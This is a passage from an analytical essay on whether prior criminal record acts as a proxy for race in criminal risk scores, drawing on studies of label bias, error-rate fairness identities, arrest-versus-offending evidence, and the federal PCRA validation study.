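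### What happens to the weights when race is missing

In the second version of the detection model, 32.9% of people with a prior arrest had a new arrest in the pooled data, compared with 21.4% of people without a prior arrest. A race-blind score would add 11.5 points for a prior arrest. Including group in a linear model would reduce that weight to 8.3 points, so more than a quarter of the race-blind weight came from leaving group out.

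This happens whenever a model omits something that predicts the outcome and is correlated with an input. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, apply the standard algebra to race and call the result a proxy effect. Suppose that the chance of a new arrest follows a simple rule, in which "record" is 1 for people with a prior record and 0 for others, and "race" is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for White ones:

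chance of arrest = a + b × record + c × race

Because records and race are correlated, someone who knows a defendant's record can partly guess the defendant's race. The best guess of this simple kind is

race = d + e × record

where e is the Black share of people with a record minus the Black share of people without one. A model that leaves out race has to use this guess instead. Substituting the second line into the first gives

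chance of arrest = (a + c × d) + (b + c × e) × record

Omitting race changes the weight on prior record from b to b + c × e. The term b is the weight prior record has as a predictor among people of the same race, and c × e is the weight added because prior record is correlated with race.

Yang and Dobbie illustrate this with a model that predicts whether defendants will miss a court date. In their example, 40 of 50 Black defendants and 15 of 50 White defendants have a record. When the model includes race, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted chance, and being Black adds 33.0. When the model leaves race out, the weight on a record rises to 70.7 points. The formula accounts for the increase. About 73% of the defendants with records are Black, compared with 22% of those without, so e, the difference between these shares, is 0.505. Multiplying e by the 0.330 weight on being Black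 gives 0.167, or 16.7 points.

The example also shows that the same score can be a proxy in both the stand-in and carrier senses. With the inflated weight, the average predicted risk is 67% for Black defendants and 32% for White defendants. With the weight of 54.1 applied to everyone, the averages are 64% and 37%, so the gap shrinks from 35 points to 27. The 8 points that disappear came from the record standing in for race. The other 27 remain because Black defendants are more likely to have a record, and a record predicts missing court among people of the same race.

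The proxy effect disappears if either c or e is zero. If Black and White defendants with the same record had the same chance of arrest, c would be zero, and omitting race would not inflate the weight on a prior record, even if Black defendants were far more likely to have one. A correlation between prior record and race is therefore not enough to show that prior record stands in for race. If Black defendants had a lower chance of arrest than White defendants with the same record, c would be negative, and omitting race would make the weight on a record too small.

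This derivation doesn't require biased policing. Race might predict arrest because police treat people differently, or because of hardships that the model doesn't measure. According to Yang and Dobbie, Virginia's sentencing commission found that race was highly predictive of reoffending when it developed its instrument. It decided that race was "standing in" for things like economic deprivation, poor schools and limited job opportunities, and left it out. But any inputs the commission kept that were correlated with race could still absorb some of its predictive power.

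The same applies when designers remove some of those inputs. If an instrument drops employment because it is correlated with race, prior record may take on some of the weight that employment had. The size of this effect depends on how the inputs overlap, which has to be measured in real data.

### Label bias and the case for using fewer facts

Missing information can distort a risk score's weights, but adding more information can also make its predictions worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove that this can happen when there is label bias. Designers often assume instead that useful facts improve a prediction and useless ones do no harm.

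The detection model with occasional and frequent offenders shows why. Suppose its two groups are two neighbourhoods, one lightly policed and the other heavily policed. A score based only on prior arrests ranks everyone with an arrest above everyone without one, which is sensible because frequent offenders are more common among people with arrests. Adding neighbourhood makes the score better at predicting new arrests but much worse at predicting offending. It now ranks people with no record from the heavily policed area above people with a record from the lightly policed area, because they are more likely to have a new arrest (28% compared with 22%), even though they are far less likely to be frequent offenders (29% compared with 71%).

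An arrest record depends on both behaviour and policing. If two people have the same number of arrests, the one who lives where police catch more offenders has probably committed fewer offences. Because past behaviour is a guide to future behaviour, that person is also probably less likely to offend again. But heavy policing makes a new arrest more likely for any given offence. Once the score takes account of prior arrests, living in a heavily policed area therefore points towards less offending but more arrests.

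Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this reasoning into a test. Take people who are alike on every other feature in the model. If a feature is positively correlated with the recorded outcome among those people but negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse, then a model that leaves the feature out will predict the true outcome better. The same conclusion follows if the feature is useful for predicting the recorded outcome but has no correlation at all with the true one. This version of the result applies when the feature adds a fixed amount to the prediction for each unit of the feature. A more general theorem covers other models. It measures error by squaring the difference between the prediction and the true outcome and averaging over everyone, and gives

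error with the feature − error without it = V − 2C

V, which can't be negative, is the extra variation that the feature creates in the scores of people who are otherwise alike. C is the covariance between those people's scores and their true outcomes, so it is positive if higher scores go with more offending. The error increases if C is zero, because the feature has only added noise, or if C is negative, because the feature has moved scores in the wrong direction.

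The equation also means that a feature can do harm even when it passes the opposite-signs test. If C is positive but less than half of V, the scores move in the right direction but by too much. For example, people in one neighbourhood might offend slightly more than others but have a much higher arrest rate because of policing. A score fitted to arrests would exaggerate the difference in offending, and leaving neighbourhood out might be better.

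To see how strongly neighbourhood must affect behaviour before including neighbourhood in the score reduces error, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use a model in which policing and behaviour both affect arrests, with everything on a common scale. They set the direct effect of neighbourhood on arrests, the link between behaviour and arrests, and the link between past and future behaviour all at 0.4. Their formulas then imply opposite signs whenever the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour is below about 0.09. Even above that level, leaving neighbourhood out gives the smaller error until the effect reaches about 0.38, almost as strong as the direct effect on arrests.

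Neighbourhood could plausibly fail this test in practice, because police activity varies by place. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, for example, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) found large differences between places in the chance that a violent offence leads to arrest. The theorem supports leaving location out of a score, as many common instruments already do. The theorem doesn't require unequal policing of racial groups as such. But if Black defendants were more likely to live in heavily policed areas, a score that included address would raise their predicted risk for reasons unrelated to their behaviour.

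The theorem's implications for prior record depend on how prior arrests relate to offending. In the first detection model, where everyone offends equally, a prior arrest predicts new arrests in the pooled data but is unrelated to offending, so the score should omit it. In the second, a prior arrest is associated with both more offending and more arrests, so the opposite-signs test gives no reason to omit it. Random error in the arrest data wouldn't be a reason to omit it either. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by noise unrelated to any of the features, using more information never makes the prediction worse on average.

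An analyst can calculate a feature's correlation with arrest but not its correlation with offending, which depends on offences that nobody recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore took 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county and simulated future offending under a range of assumptions. The model without location did better if people arrested in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and with the same number of arrests, while the model with location did better if they offended sufficiently more. The researchers couldn't tell from the data which assumption was true.

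Label bias also complicates the claim that making a score fairer makes it less accurate. A change that makes a score worse at predicting arrests might still make it better at predicting crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) makes this argument about COMPAS. The argument is a good reason to distrust accuracy figures based on arrests, but nobody can confirm that a change improved predictions of crime without independent evidence of who offended.

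### Unequal rates of rearrest

A score can burden one racial group more than another even if policing is fair and a given score corresponds to the same rearrest rate in both groups. In the first section's example, 40% of high scorers and 10% of low scorers in each group were rearrested, but 500 of 1,000 Black defendants scored high, compared with 250 of 1,000 White defendants.

The score's errors also differed by race. Of the 1,000 Black defendants, 750 had no new arrest, and the score was high for 300 of them, a false positive rate of 40%. Among White defendants, 825 had no new arrest, and the score was high for 150 of them, a rate of 18%. Among defendants who were not rearrested, then, Black defendants were more than twice as likely as White defendants to get a high score.

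Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the identity that connects these numbers:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

The base rate, p, is the share of the group who are arrested again. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people with high scores who are arrested again. The false negative rate is the share of people arrested again who had low scores.

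The identity is a way of counting mistaken high scores. In the example, 25% of Black defendants had a new arrest, and 80% of those had high scores. For every 1,000 Black defendants, that is 200 correct high scores. A PPV of 40% means three mistaken high scores for every two correct ones, so there are 300 mistakes among the 750 people with no new arrest, or 40%. Among White defendants, 17.5% had a new arrest, and 57% of those had high scores. For every 1,000, that is 100 correct high scores and 150 mistakes among the 825 people with no new arrest, or 18%.

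If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't also have the same false positive and false negative rates, unless all high scores are correct or all are wrong. Chouldechova tested this implication on COMPAS scores for 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants were rearrested. Among White defendants with high scores, 59% were rearrested (the PPV). *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a false positive rate of 23% and a false negative rate of 48% for White defendants, which fit the identity relating these error rates to the PPV and base rate. If COMPAS had the same PPV and false negative rate for Black defendants, their higher base rate alone would raise the false positive rate to about 37%.

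Keeping the false positive rate for Black defendants at 23% with the same PPV would mean missing about 70% of those who were later rearrested. Designers could instead let a high score mean different things for the two groups, for example by using a different cut-off for each race. That would make the errors more equal, but the process would no longer be race-blind.

Unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment if a high score adds time to a sentence. Chouldechova shows that, among people who will not be rearrested, the racial difference in average punishment is the added time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high score adds 12 months in the earlier example, Black defendants in this group serve an average of 2.6 months more than White defendants. Among people who will be rearrested, 80% of Black defendants and 57% of White defendants receive a high score, so the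 Black defendants serve an average of 2.7 months more.

Prior record accounts for only part of the racial difference in COMPAS errors. Among defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. COMPAS uses many other inputs, and these results don't show which of them produced the remaining difference.

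Unequal error rates are also debatable evidence that a score is unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that accurate prediction is expected to produce them when groups have different distributions of risk. Making the rates equal usually means treating some low-risk people in one group as high risk, or some high-risk people in another as low risk. They argue that people with the same risk should get the same treatment, even if one group then has more false positives. This argument is strong if the risk estimates measure offending, but much weaker if they mostly measure the chance of getting caught.

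Corbett-Davies and Goel also warn that a score is not necessarily fair just because it means the same thing for each group. A bank could base credit scores on neighbourhood alone, ignoring each applicant's income and credit history. If White and minority applicants from the same neighbourhood defaulted at the same rate, a given score would indicate the same risk of default for both groups. The bank could still use the scores to refuse loans to reliable minority applicants from poorer areas. A sentencing score could have the same defect if it relied on a crude count of prior arrests and ignored facts that would distinguish low-risk from high-risk people with the same count.

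Better inputs would reduce the errors, but they wouldn't remove the disparity in punishment. If judges in Broward County had an instrument with no false positives or false negatives, and imprisoned exactly those who would be rearrested, they would imprison 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants. Harcourt's concern about the racial make-up of prisons therefore applies even when the scores are accurate.

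Designers also could not solve the problem by finding inputs that carry no information about race. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that, when base rates differ, inputs that carry no information about group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, have no predictive power. Suppose a long record is equally common among Black and White people who will be rearrested, and equally common among Black and White people who won't be. If a larger share of one group will be rearrested, a long record can be equally common in the two groups overall only if it is unrelated to rearrest.

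Biased policing can create unequal base rates, though they can also arise without it. The base rates in Chouldechova's identity are, as she acknowledges, rates of rearrest, not of reoffending. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova show that if the two groups really reoffended at the same rate, the gaps in error rates could be larger than they appear in rearrest data. They suppose that police caught every Black defendant who reoffended but missed enough White defendants who did to hide that 51% of each group reoffended.

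The true error rates for White defendants then depend on the scores of the reoffenders who weren't caught, which arrest data alone can't show. If all of them had low scores, the paper's bounds put the White false negative rate at about 60% rather than 48%, so COMPAS would have rated even more White reoffenders low-risk than the arrest data suggest. If all of them had high scores, the White false positive rate would be about 4% rather than 23%, and the racial gap in false positives would be much wider than in the arrest data.

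## Crime surveys and arrest records: does prior record measure offending or policing?

The models in the last section assumed some chance that an offence leads to an arrest. Nobody can work out that chance from arrest records alone, because they leave out the offences that police never solved or never heard about. The chance matters because Harcourt's second premise, that prior record has become a proxy for race, is strongest if police choices produced Black defendants' longer records. If those records mostly reflect offending, they still carry racial disparity into sentences, but a court could more plausibly defend using them.

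Arrest rates can differ widely by race before anyone calculates a risk score, as they do in Minnesota. The Robina Institute's *Reassessing, Rethinking, Revising*, a speech by the chair of the state's sentencing commission, reports that Minneapolis police made 8,550 adult arrests in 2019. Black people accounted for 60% of those arrests but less than a fifth of the city's population, while White people accounted for about a quarter of arrests and 60% of the population. Police therefore arrested Black people at roughly seven times the rate for White people, per head. Native Americans were 1% of the population and 9% of arrests. In neighbouring Saint Paul, the arrest rate for Black people was more than three times the rate for White people.

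These ratios are rough because the population figures include children and the arrest figures include visitors. They also don't show who committed offences, so they are consistent with differential selection, differential participation or any mixture of the two.

To separate offending from policing, researchers need evidence of offending that doesn't start with an arrest. Victim surveys ask a sample of the public about crimes against them, including crimes they never reported, and what the offender looked like. Self-report surveys ask people about their own offences and arrests. Police incident reports cover crimes known to the police, whether or not anyone was caught, so researchers can count how many ended in an arrest. The best method depends on the crime. Victims usually see the offender in a robbery but seldom in a burglary, and drug possession has no victim to interview.

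### From arrests to prisons

In classic research from 1982, the criminologist Alfred Blumstein asked what the racial make-up of prisons would be if it matched that of arrests for each type of offence. In 1979, Black people made up 49.1% of state prisoners, compared with the 43.5% expected from arrests. That is 0.96 Black prisoners for every White prisoner, compared with an expected 0.77. Dividing 0.77 by 0.96 gives 80%, which Blumstein took as the share of the disparity that arrests accounted for.

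Beck and Blumstein (2017), in *Racial Disproportionality in U.S. State Prisons*, repeated the calculation for 2011 and got about 70%. Other researchers had found much lower figures for 2004 and 2008, which suggested that discrimination was getting worse. Beck and Blumstein traced most of the drop to the way those researchers counted Hispanic prisoners. Arrest statistics count most Hispanic people as White, while prison statistics list them separately. Leaving Hispanic prisoners out of the prison figures therefore removes many people who would be counted as White in arrest statistics, which raises the Black share of the remaining prisoners. For 2011, this choice alone lowers the estimate from 70% to 50%.

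The results varied widely by offence. In the 42 states with usable data, arrests accounted for 88% of the disparity among people in prison for murder, 70% for robbery, 68% for burglary, 56% for aggravated assault and 52% for both drug possession and drug trafficking.

These percentages do not separate differences in offending from differences in policing, because the method starts at arrest. If police arrested Black drug users at twice the rate of White drug users, the extra arrests would count as disparity "accounted for". *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023), a review of the research by a National Academies expert committee, makes a similar objection about police deployment. The remainder does not measure discrimination either. Beck and Blumstein note that it may include differences in prior record, which judges take into account, so part of it could be the effect Harcourt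 describes, in which longer records lead to longer sentences.

Langan (1985), in *Racism on Trial*, avoided the first problem by using victims' descriptions instead of arrests. For each crime, Langan calculated the share of White offenders described by victims who went to prison, then applied that share to the Black offenders. In 1979, for example, victims who had gone to the police described 209,319 White robbers, and states admitted 7,450 White people to prison for robbery, or 3.6%. The same rate for the 313,979 Black robbers would have produced 11,178 admissions, compared with the actual number of 10,205.

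Across seven crimes, Langan's method predicted 97% of Black prison admissions in 1973, 84% in 1979 and 85% in 1982. Langan concluded that racial differences in participation in crime explained most of the racial make-up of admissions. For individual crimes, though, some predictions were far too high and others far too low. In 1979, states admitted about a thousand fewer Black people for robbery than predicted, but more than twice as many as predicted for aggravated assault (2,597 rather than 1,111).

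Victim surveys also count offences, not offenders. A man who robs five people appears five times, so the surveys can't show how many people in each group offend. This matters less when comparing the surveys with arrests, which can also count the same person repeatedly.

### Violent offences

Victims' descriptions are most useful for violent crime. In 1982, between 92% and 97% of the victims of rape, robbery and assault in Langan's data could describe their attackers. The criminologist Michael Hindelang had already compared such descriptions with national arrest figures for 1974. The Black share of robbers was identical in the two sources. For rape and assault, the Black share of arrests was slightly higher than victims' descriptions implied, which could reflect some selection by the police. Beck and Blumstein repeated the comparison with survey data for 2010 and found the two sources close.

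Totals can match even when some offenders are more likely to be arrested than others. Fogliato and colleagues looked for such differences in incident reports that police agencies in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White, and counted how many led to an arrest.

| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Arrest rate, White offenders |
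|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 67% | 73% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 25% | 27% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 19% | 36% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 44% | 62% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 43% | 57% |

White offenders had the higher arrest rate for every offence, contrary to what Harcourt's argument implies. Much of the gap reflects where the offences happened. In Memphis, where 89% of the people described as committing simple assault were Black, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, where 57% were Black, the arrest rate was 54%. Within each city, Black and White offenders had similar arrest rates. But half of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders happened in Memphis, compared with 5% of those with White offenders, so the statewide gap is 20 points. Detroit has the same effect on Michigan's figures.

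Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations. Police may put less effort into solving less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, and most violence occurs between people of the same race. Residents who distrust the police may also be less willing to help them find the offender. Differences in recording practices could also produce some of the variation, for instance if an agency doesn't submit incidents that ended without an arrest.

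When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime and the characteristics of the police agency, the odds of arrest were still about 27% higher for White robbers, but only 3% to 4% higher for White people who committed assault. These figures are uncertain because the estimated effect of race changed with the subset of crimes examined, and sometimes reversed. The researchers also cite a study by Lantz and Wenger that compared Black and White people who committed a crime together, which holds the circumstances of the crime constant. In that study, the Black partner was slightly more likely to be arrested.

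Incident reports leave out unreported crimes, and victims reported only two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. If victims reported Black offenders more readily, Black offenders could face a higher overall chance of arrest even with the rates in the table. Langan tested this by comparing all the offences that victims described with those they had reported to the police. The Black share of offenders was higher among the reported offences in 33 of 70 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Victims can also misjudge an offender's race, and police arrest some innocent people.

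On this evidence, Black people's longer records of robbery and serious assault are unlikely to come mainly from police arresting Black offenders more readily. For assault, the records may even understate Black people's offending relative to White people's. Individual records are still poor measures of violence. The same assault was twice as likely to lead to an arrest in Nashville as in Memphis, so a score fitted to statewide arrests would tend to underestimate the risk of violence among people in Memphis, most of whom are Black in these data. That error lowers Black defendants' scores, but it arises because police fail to catch people whose victims are mostly Black.

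### Burglary and theft

Evidence about property crime is much more limited. In Langan's 1982 data, only 5% of burglary and larceny victims and 3% of car theft victims could describe the offender. The burglars who were seen may also differ from the rest, perhaps because they were less careful or chose occupied houses.

This weakens Langan's overall result, because burglary was the most common reason for admission to prison. In 1982 the method predicted 8,036 Black admissions for burglary, and the actual number was 11,517. The difference of 3,481 is nearly three-quarters of the total gap between predicted and actual Black admissions that year, and it depends on descriptions given by 248 burglary victims. The true gap for burglary might be much larger or might not exist.

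Beck and Blumstein's figures for burglary and larceny begin with arrests, so they can't show how likely an offender is to be arrested. Zilka and colleagues had to use the same kind of victim survey for property crime, and could include only offences in which the victim knew something about the offender. A burglary arrest may be good evidence that the person arrested committed a burglary, but no one has shown whether Black and White burglars are equally likely to have one on their records.

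### Drugs and drink-driving

Officers find most drug possession by looking for it, so arrest records for it depend more on where they look and whom they search. Zilka and colleagues used National Survey on Drug Use and Health interviews from 1992 to 2019 to estimate what share of people who admitted a drug offence or drink-driving in the past year had also been arrested. Black and Hispanic men had higher arrest rates than White men for both types of offence.

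People may not answer such questions truthfully. The National Academies cite a long line of research in which Black respondents left out more of their recorded arrests than White respondents did. If that happened here, the real gap in arrest rates is wider than the gap in the survey data. But if Black respondents were also less willing to admit drug use, the survey would count too few Black users who avoided arrest, and the gap would look too wide. The survey also misses people in prison, whose arrest rates are presumably high.

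The National Academies point out that if drug dealing happens in public more often in Black and Latino neighbourhoods, tougher drug laws will lead to more arrests there. Researchers have disagreed about whether such neighbourhood differences explain racial disparity in Seattle's arrests for drug dealing. Beckett and colleagues (2006) found that neighbourhood crime did not explain it. Engel and colleagues (2012), using slightly different data from a few years later, found that calls from the public explained nearly all of it.

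Engel's result would help clear Seattle's police of bias, but it wouldn't make an arrest record a fair measure of drug dealing. Residents call the police about the dealer they can see on the corner, while someone who sells the same amount from an apartment may never get a record. A score that counts arrests would rate the first dealer as riskier whether or not the police were biased.

Drug cases also show some of the largest increases in disparity after arrest. Counting only Black and White people, with Hispanic people included in both groups, Black people accounted for 33% of drug arrests in 2010 and 48% of people in state prison for drugs in 2011. Of the three types of crime, drug offences therefore best support Harcourt's premise. A drug record reflects how visible a person's conduct was and how hard the police were looking, and both seem to have differed by race.

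### Where police patrol

Many drug arrests begin with a stop. The National Academies list many studies in which neighbourhoods with more Black residents had more stops, searches or arrests, even after the researchers adjusted for other features of the neighbourhood. There is disagreement about how much of this policing is a response to crime.

The most informative recent study in their review is Neil's 2021 analysis of stop-and-frisk, the New York police practice of stopping and searching large numbers of pedestrians. Neil found that neighbourhood violence was the main driver of racial disparity in stops, which supports the view that police go where the crime is. But officers stopped people on less suspicion in minority neighbourhoods, whatever their race. A person's own race also made a strong difference in every kind of neighbourhood.

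The lower standard of suspicion could affect prior records even if officers treated Black and White people on the same street alike. A White man living there would also be stopped, and perhaps arrested, more often than he would be elsewhere. But because American cities are segregated, far more Black men live where police apply that standard.

*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) estimated racial disparities in how often New York police frisked the pedestrians they stopped. Among people with a similar risk of carrying a weapon, the estimated disparity between Black and White pedestrians was about 2.0, where 1 would mean equal treatment. Adjusting for the police precinct and the type of location, such as public housing, barely changed that figure but lowered the one for Hispanic pedestrians from 1.9 to 1.6. Differences between precincts therefore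 can't explain why officers frisked Black pedestrians more often than White pedestrians with a similar risk.

By contrast, *Not as Simple as It Looked* (2024) found that neighbourhood disadvantage neutralised the association between race and arrests for violent crime across 291 small areas of Cincinnati. The study presents this as a reason to address poverty instead of focusing only on racial disparity. But disadvantage can both increase offending and attract more police, so the result doesn't show which produced the arrests. It also covers only violent crime, where the case for biased arrests was already weak.

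Adjusting for place can hide bias as well as explain disparity. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) points out that an officer who associates minority status with crime may choose to patrol blocks with more minority residents. A study that compares people on the same block will miss that choice. Stop records also omit people whom officers noticed but didn't stop, so they can't show how many White people were not stopped in circumstances where a Black person would have been.

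Even the number of people at risk of a stop is hard to establish, because people on a street at noon may not live there. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) addresses this by adding mobile phone location data to an analysis of New York's stops from 2003 to 2013. Traffic stops raise a similar problem. For *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017), Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues compiled records of over 60 million stops by state patrols in 20 states. Officers stopped Black drivers more often than White drivers relative to each group's driving-age population, but the researchers caution that differences in driving might explain this.

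Surveys and police records also differ on the size of the racial disparity in stops. In a later and larger set of records described by the National Academies, the stop rate per person was about 40% higher for Black motorists than for White motorists. But in a 2018 national survey, Black and White people reported being stopped by police at roughly equal rates. Black respondents may underreport stops, as they do arrests, but no one has established this.

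Early contact with the police may also make later arrests more likely. The National Academies describe a study by McGlynn-Wright and colleagues (2022) that followed Black and White schoolchildren in Seattle until they were 20. Among the Black children, those who had contact with the police by eighth grade were 11 times as likely as the rest to be arrested as young adults. Early contact had no such effect for White children. The researchers adjusted for the offences the children admitted, but children who attract police attention may differ in ways they don't admit. If the effect is real, it is an example of the ratchet Harcourt described, and it starts well before the children could have an adult record.

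### What missing offences do to a risk score

Zilka and colleagues' simulation, described in the last section, shows how these differences might affect scores. They estimated each group's offences by dividing its arrests by its arrest rate. Suppose that police arrest White drug users for 5% of their offences and Black users for 10%. One arrest then represents 20 offences by a White man but only 10 by a Black man. A Black man with 20 estimated offences would therefore have two arrests, and the extra arrest would raise his score.

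The researchers ran the comparison for all their offence types together. When they matched people on estimated offences instead of arrests, the gap between similar Black and White people rose from 1.1% to 7.1% of the range of a scale that predicts any new arrest, and from 0.9% to 4.7% of the range of a scale that predicts arrest for violence. They think drug and drink-driving arrests probably explain why the gap grew more on the first scale. The gap also grew more for men than for women, whose arrest rates differed less by race.

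The main figures assume that people with arrest records committed all the offences in their group, which can't be true of drug use. When the researchers assumed these people committed a smaller share, the gap between Black and White people stayed fairly stable. The results for Hispanic people varied much more, and the researchers consider them unreliable.

A more serious weakness is that the simulation applies national arrest rates to one Texas county. To see how much local differences might matter, the researchers multiplied the arrest rates for Black people by up to five, which roughly doubled the gaps in scores. They did not test a smaller racial difference in arrest rates, so the tests don't show how far the gaps would shrink if Harris County's police were more even-handed than police nationally. Still, the simulation makes it likely that matching people on arrests hides some of the disparity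 in scores.

Zilka and colleagues recommend that designers consider giving less weight to arrests for offences, such as drug possession, where the chance of arrest differs greatly between groups. The federal scoresheet in the first section does not do this when it counts arrests. The 24-year-old in that example had three arrests for drug possession and one for robbery. If he is Black, the robbery arrest is probably about as good evidence of his conduct as it would be for a White man from the same city. His drug arrests are probably weaker evidence than a White man's would be, because a White man who used drugs just as often would have been less likely to be arrested three times. If one of the arrests had been for burglary, there would be no good basis for deciding whether to discount it.

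## Validation studies: do scores mean the same for Black and White defendants?

Validation studies test whether a particular risk score predicts equally well for Black and White defendants. They follow people after an official has scored them and record who is arrested again. Crime surveys help show how well an arrest record reflects offending, but they can't show whether a score predicts equally well for both groups, because that depends on the instrument.

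For a long time, few validation studies examined race. Skeem and Lowenkamp cite a review of 53 studies of risk instruments in American corrections, only three of which allowed a comparison of accuracy by race. None of the three reported a formal test of predictive bias or the groups' average scores. Skeem and Lowenkamp's own study of the federal PCRA reported both.

### Testing the federal scoresheet

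Skeem and Lowenkamp started with 150,614 people whom probation officers had scored between 2010 and 2013. They dropped those with less than a year of follow-up, those with missing items, and those who were neither Black nor non-Hispanic White, which left 48,475. They then matched Black people at random with White people of the same age and sex who had committed the same type of offence. This produced 16,537 pairs, or 33,074 people. (The abstract of their June 2016 manuscript gives 34,794, but the methods and tables use the smaller figure.)

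The study matched Black and White people to separate race from traits correlated with it, such as age, since the Black group was younger on average. Matching excluded about a third of the eligible Black people, presumably because too few White people shared their age and offence. The average follow-up was nearly three years.

To test for predictive bias, Skeem and Lowenkamp used a model of this form:

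log odds of arrest = a + b × score + c × race + d × (score × race)

The odds of arrest are the chance of an arrest divided by the chance of no arrest. The researchers fitted the model with the score alone, then added race, then an interaction between score and race, and checked at each step whether the predictions improved. If adding race helps, Black and White people with the same score have different arrest rates. If adding the interaction helps, an extra point on the score raises the odds of arrest more in one group than in the other.

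| PCRA category | Any arrest: Black | Any arrest: White | Violent arrest: Black | Violent arrest: White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Low/moderate | 30% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 49% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| High | 62% | 66% | 23% | 19% |

Each extra point on the PCRA raised the odds of any arrest by about 30%, and neither race nor the last term significantly improved the predictions. Race did significantly improve predictions of violent arrest. At the same score, White people's odds of a violent arrest were 17% lower than Black people's, so the PCRA modestly overstated White people's risk of violence relative to Black people's.

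Skeem and Lowenkamp counted a difference as significant only if chance alone would produce it less than once in 1,000 samples. Both differences for any arrest would have met the usual standard of one in 20. A strict threshold normally reduces false alarms, but it also makes it easier to conclude that a score has no bias. They argue that almost any difference meets the usual standard in a sample this large. The table mostly supports them, since a gap between 49% and 48% has little practical importance.

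Without the matching, among all 48,475 people, White people had 19% lower odds of any arrest and 26% lower odds of violent arrest than Black people with the same score. Probation officers score everyone, so these figures are closer to how the PCRA works in practice. They don't prove that the score is lenient towards Black people, because heavier policing of Black people can produce the same gap, as it did in the detection models. That explanation is plausible for drug arrests, but less so for robbery and assault.

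Another common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC for violent arrest was 0.72 among Black people and 0.75 among White people, and for any arrest it was 0.71 and 0.74. The PCRA was slightly better at ranking White people by risk. But similar AUCs don't show that a score means the same thing in both groups. If every Black person scored three points too high, their ranking relative to one another, and so their AUC, would not change.

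### Where the gap in scores comes from

In the matched sample, the average score out of 18 was 7.37 for Black people and 6.23 for White people, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations (Cohen's d). In the unmatched sample, the averages were 7.65 and 5.79, a difference of 0.56 standard deviations.

Skeem and Lowenkamp lead with the smaller figure because they wanted the effect of race alone. The larger figure matters more for disparate impact, since the Black and White people who come before a court or parole board also differ in other ways. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group, and officials set a cut-off that 16% of White people exceed. Then 25% of Black people would exceed it with a d of 0.34, and 33% with a d of 0.56.

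They also describe the gap as similar to the one in guideline criminal history scores, where d ranged from 0.19 to 0.29 across four jurisdictions. Those figures appear to compare the people sentenced without matching them, so they are better compared with the unmatched 0.56, which is about twice the top of that range. Even this comparison is loose, because federal supervision and those jurisdictions handle different people.

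Criminal history accounted for 66% of the gap in the matched sample, and employment and education for 28%. Social networks and attitudes added a little, while White people scored slightly higher on substance abuse. The criminal history domain includes two points for age, but these can't explain its share of the gap because the people in each pair were the same age. The number of prior arrests alone accounted for 43% of the difference in that domain.

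The PCRA's criminal history domain alone predicted violent arrest almost as well as the whole scoresheet, with an AUC of 0.71 for Black people and 0.75 for White people. Adding the other four domains produced a small but statistically significant improvement. Most of the PCRA's power to rank people by risk of violence comes from their records and their age. This is better evidence for Harcourt's claim that risk has collapsed into prior record than any count of the items on the scoresheet.

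Skeem and Lowenkamp warn designers against limiting a tool to criminal history, citing research in which broader tools predicted better and were less correlated with race. Their results give little support to either point, since the full PCRA score and its criminal history domain had the same racial gap (d = 0.34) and nearly the same accuracy.

Criminal history contributed most to the gap in scores, but of the five domains it also came closest to having the same meaning for both groups. At the same substance abuse score, White people's odds of any arrest were 31% lower than Black people's. Some items may measure different things in different groups. Being unmarried adds a point for poor social networks, but it is more common among Black Americans and may be a weaker sign of how much support they have. A commission that removed items for failing the test of predictive bias would keep criminal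 history, the domain that matters most to Harcourt.

### Proxy or mediator

Skeem and Lowenkamp reply to Harcourt that criminal history is a mediator and not a proxy. They base this on three questions from Kraemer and colleagues: which of two factors comes first, whether they are correlated, and whether one alone or some combination best predicts the outcome.

Race comes before criminal history in time, and the correlation between them was 0.17. Violent arrest had a correlation of 0.21 with criminal history but only 0.05 with race. Criminal history therefore fails Skeem and Lowenkamp's strict definition of a proxy, because race alone is far from the best predictor. They also found that 76% of the association between race and violent arrest runs through criminal history, which makes criminal history a partial mediator.

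A criminal record can meet Kraemer's criteria for a partial mediator even when policing is considerably biased. In the detection model with occasional and frequent offenders, the record would qualify because group and record together predict a new arrest better than either does alone. But in that model, policing produces the entire difference between the groups' records, and leaving group out inflates the record's weight.

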